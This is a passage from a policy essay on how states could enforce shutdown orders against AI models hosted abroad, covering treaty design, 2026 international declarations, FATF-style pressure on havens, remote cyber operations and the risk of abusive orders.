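- **Deletion.** Nobody deletes the weights until courts in both countries have approved it. Until then, the host's court reviews the suspension every six months.
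- **Compensation.** If the order fails, the ordering state pays for the lost business.

The order would have to identify the model, which is harder than identifying a person. A digital fingerprint can match an exact copy of a file, but changing one number in the weights produces a different fingerprint. The treaty would have to cover modified versions, and experts would sometimes have to decide how much retraining makes a model a new one.

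The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would not have qualified, because no court had approved it and it restricted only foreigners' access.

Compensation would discourage careless orders. If a service earned $10 million a day and a court lifted the suspension after 30 days, the ordering state would owe $300 million. A rich government might still pay that to take a rival's product off the market for a month, so the host's review would matter more than compensation.

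EU judges have also found that they need such a review, even among countries that share a supreme court. In 2018 an Irish judge was unsure whether to send a suspected drug trafficker to Poland, whose government had made its courts less independent. The EU's Court of Justice held that she could refuse if he personally faced a real risk of an unfair trial. A treaty that included both the United States and China would start with far less trust than EU countries have in each other.

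### What governments had signed by late 2026

In September 2026, leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents and common standards. They also wanted UN members to explore an institution that could verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement gives this institution no power to have a dangerous model stopped.

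The next day the number of countries stood at 21. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were still missing (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*). Most of the world's AI chips are in those six countries.

The Paris Call of 9 November comes closer to the subject. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. This covers the easy case, in which a developer runs its own model and obeys shutdown orders. A stolen copy on someone else's servers is outside the developer's control. No government promised to carry out another government's order.

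The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and was still open to others. The Dutch version, dated a day later, added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained it was too weak.

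In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). That month, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described the channel as a way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. His remarks, which the Treasury released on 11 November, included no start date or procedure for handling alerts (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

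The channel could still be useful. If a stolen American model turned up in a Shanghai data centre, Washington could tell Beijing within hours instead of sending a formal request and waiting months. But Beijing could then ignore the message or take the model for itself.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made the broadest call. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

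Common evaluation methods are the part of these texts that would most help a treaty on shutdown orders. A judge in the host state could rerun the test that prompted the order instead of relying on a foreign government's word. The texts otherwise fall far short of such a treaty, since none obliges a state to stop a model at another state's request.

Lancieri and his co-authors give a reason to expect slow progress on cooperation between states. Competition authorities learned to coordinate their reviews of large mergers because one country's veto could block a deal everywhere. Even that cooperation is weakening as governments pursue industrial policy, and AI affects national security much more than most mergers do.

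The main objection to a treaty is that a country hoping to become a haven would not join, but it might do so in exchange for access to chips. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. A treaty could make access to such a pool depend on enforcing shutdown orders, so that a small country would have more to gain from membership than from sheltering one model.

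### Making refusal expensive

Rich countries have pressured financial havens for decades. In June 2000 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, published its first list of uncooperative countries and territories. The fifteen on the list included Panama, Liechtenstein and the Cayman Islands. Banks elsewhere had to take extra care with customers from those places, which made business there slower and more expensive.

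The Cayman Islands, Panama and Liechtenstein changed their laws and left the FATF's list within a year. Nauru, a Pacific island with about ten thousand inhabitants, had licensed some 400 banks that had no physical presence there. In December 2001 the FATF asked its members to take countermeasures, and Nauru abolished the banks and left the list in 2005. Myanmar, the last of the 23 places on the list, came off in 2006.

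Later research suggests that the lists do change behaviour. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing faster than comparable ones. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being placed on the FATF's "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Argentina was on that list from 2011 to 2014 and tightened its laws on money laundering and terrorist financing in the first year.

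The same pressure has had little success against governments that are already isolated, such as North Korea, which has faced FATF countermeasures since 2011. Powerful countries can also escape it. For a study published in 2014, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms, asking them to set up anonymous companies. Firms in the traditional tax havens followed the identification rules more often than firms in rich countries, including the United States.

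A similar list for AI would name host states that repeatedly ignored valid shutdown orders. Members could make their banks, chip suppliers and cloud companies apply extra checks to customers in those states, or stop dealing with them. That would probably have worried Argentina, which needs foreign investors to build its data centres, but it would have much less effect on China.

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a global minimum tax, under which multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 percent wherever they operate. Suppose a subsidiary earns €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5 percent. Leaving aside some deductions, the parent company's country can collect the missing €10 million. The haven's lower rate no longer saves the company money, so the haven has a reason to collect the tax itself.

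Several havens drew that conclusion. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15 percent for large multinationals from January 2025, and Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man brought in similar taxes that year. But in January 2026, after the United States threatened retaliatory taxes, the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the agreement's main cross-border rules.

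The tax is a poor precedent for shutdowns, because one country can collect money that another has declined to collect, but it cannot carry out a shutdown that another has refused. The FATF's method fits better. A coalition could make the AI system less profitable by forbidding its own citizens and companies to use it, and the host state would then decide whether the remaining customers justified continuing to host it.

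Pressure on a host state also takes time to work. In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya for refusing to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya surrendered them in 1999, after Britain and the United States had accepted a trial under Scottish law in the Netherlands. The suspects were still in Libya after seven years, but somebody could copy an AI system's weights to another country on the first day of sanctions.

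### Disabling servers without permission

If pressure failed, Country A's military or police could break into the servers over the internet and stop the model. US Cyber Command did something similar in 2016, when it used stolen passwords to get into the Islamic State's propaganda accounts, locked out the administrators and deleted files. Some of the files were on servers outside the war zone, and American officials argued for weeks about whether to warn the host countries. They did warn some. The Islamic State later restored much of the material elsewhere.

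In 2019, French police took over a server near Paris that controlled about 850,000 infected computers, most of them in Latin America, and used it to make the malicious software delete itself. They apparently did not ask permission from each country where the computers were located. The computers' owners had reason to welcome the operation, but the owner of an AI system moved abroad to avoid shutdown would not welcome a similar one.

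Governments disagree about whether such an operation violates the host state's sovereignty, and *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts them into three camps. The paper covers the theft and corruption of AI models, but the right-hand column applies the same positions to a remote shutdown.

| Legal position | Who holds it | Remote shutdown of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access violates sovereignty | France, the African Union | Unlawful from the moment of entry |
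| A violation requires physical damage, loss of function or interference with government functions | Japan and most Western states, following the Tallinn Manual, a guide by legal experts | Probably unlawful if the server stops working, less clear if only one program does |
| Sovereignty is not yet a separate rule in cyberspace | Britain, while the United States avoids a clear position | Unlawful only under another rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention |

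Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the strictest view, partly because the African Union's 55 members have adopted it. That may be right, but custom also depends on what states do, and many break into foreign networks. Japan, for example, has authorised its officials to carry out "remote access and neutralization measures". The French operation is also hard to reconcile with France's position, unless it matters legally that the infected computers contacted the server near Paris themselves.

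The *Lotus* rule also creates a difficulty, because a police officer in Country A who remotely logs in to a server in Country B to enforce a court order may be exercising A's power on B's territory.

International law allows countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. Country B breaks no general rule of international law by declining to enforce A's order. It might break one by knowingly letting the model attack hospitals in A, because the International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. A treaty on shutdown orders would give states more grounds for countermeasures, since refusing a valid order would then be a breach in itself.

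Countermeasures have to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. That favours suspending the model over wiping the disks.

Any government considering this course faces the paradox in Kurosaki's title. States that want to operate freely in other countries' networks have resisted a strict sovereignty rule, but they now need that rule to protect their own AI systems. If the United States disabled a model in a foreign data centre, arguing that no such rule existed, it would have trouble objecting when China did the same to an American model.

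The operation also has practical problems. It could damage other data on the rented server, such as a hospital's records, and the host may treat the intrusion as an attack and retaliate. It also stops only the copies that the attackers have found, which was the weakness of the campaign against the Islamic State. Bombing the data centre would also leave undiscovered copies running, and it would breach the UN Charter's ban on force unless it was done in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.

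### When refusal is the safeguard

All these responses assume that the shutdown order deserves to succeed, but some won't deserve to. A government might order a shutdown to silence a model that criticises it, help a domestic competitor, or force a foreign company to sell.

Commercial and security motives are often hard to separate. In August 2020 President Trump, citing national security, ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business. He also said that the US Treasury should receive a large share of the price. The dispute over Fable 5 ended with Anthropic giving the government earlier access to its models and some of its compute. The government may have needed both in order to judge the risk, but a country that can obtain such concessions by switching off a product will be tempted to do it again.

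International police cooperation has the same problem. Russia repeatedly asked Interpol, which circulates wanted notices among police forces, to help it find Bill Browder, an investor who had campaigned for sanctions on Russian officials. Interpol refused in 2013 because it considered the request mainly political. If every member had been required to act on Russia's request without reviewing it, Browder could have been arrested in almost any member country.

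Europeans had no way to refuse the Fable 5 order, which cut off their access to the models. Two members of the Dutch parliament asked in *Vragen van de leden Oualhadj en El Boujdaini* (Oualhadj and El Boujdaini, 2026) whether users had lost access solely because of an American decision, with no European say and no appeal. The government answered yes in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts* (Aerdts, 2026), but added that everyone else had lost access too. Four days after the cut-off, Klos and Dassen proposed a motion, *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* (2026), declaring that access to AI must not depend on other countries' unilateral decisions. It asked the government to strengthen Europe's computing infrastructure, research and talent.

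Without the weights, the Netherlands could do no more about the order than Britain had done. A haven also needs the weights and the chips to run them. If Europe acquires both to avoid depending on Washington, it will be better able to resist orders, whether abusive or justified.

How a host state should respond to a shutdown order depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Wrongly enforcing an order against a chatbot deprives the host's citizens of a useful service, and suspending the chatbot rather than shutting it down permanently can limit that loss. But if the host wrongly protects a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, no later court ruling can repair the damage. A host could reasonably demand strong evidence before stopping the chatbot, but suspend the more dangerous model on a credible suspicion.

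Country B's conduct during the dispute would also give some evidence of its motives. If it keeps selling access to the model while its judges examine the order, other governments have good reason to doubt its concern for due process. Suspending the model during that review would mean giving up the revenue, so Country B would gain nothing from delay.
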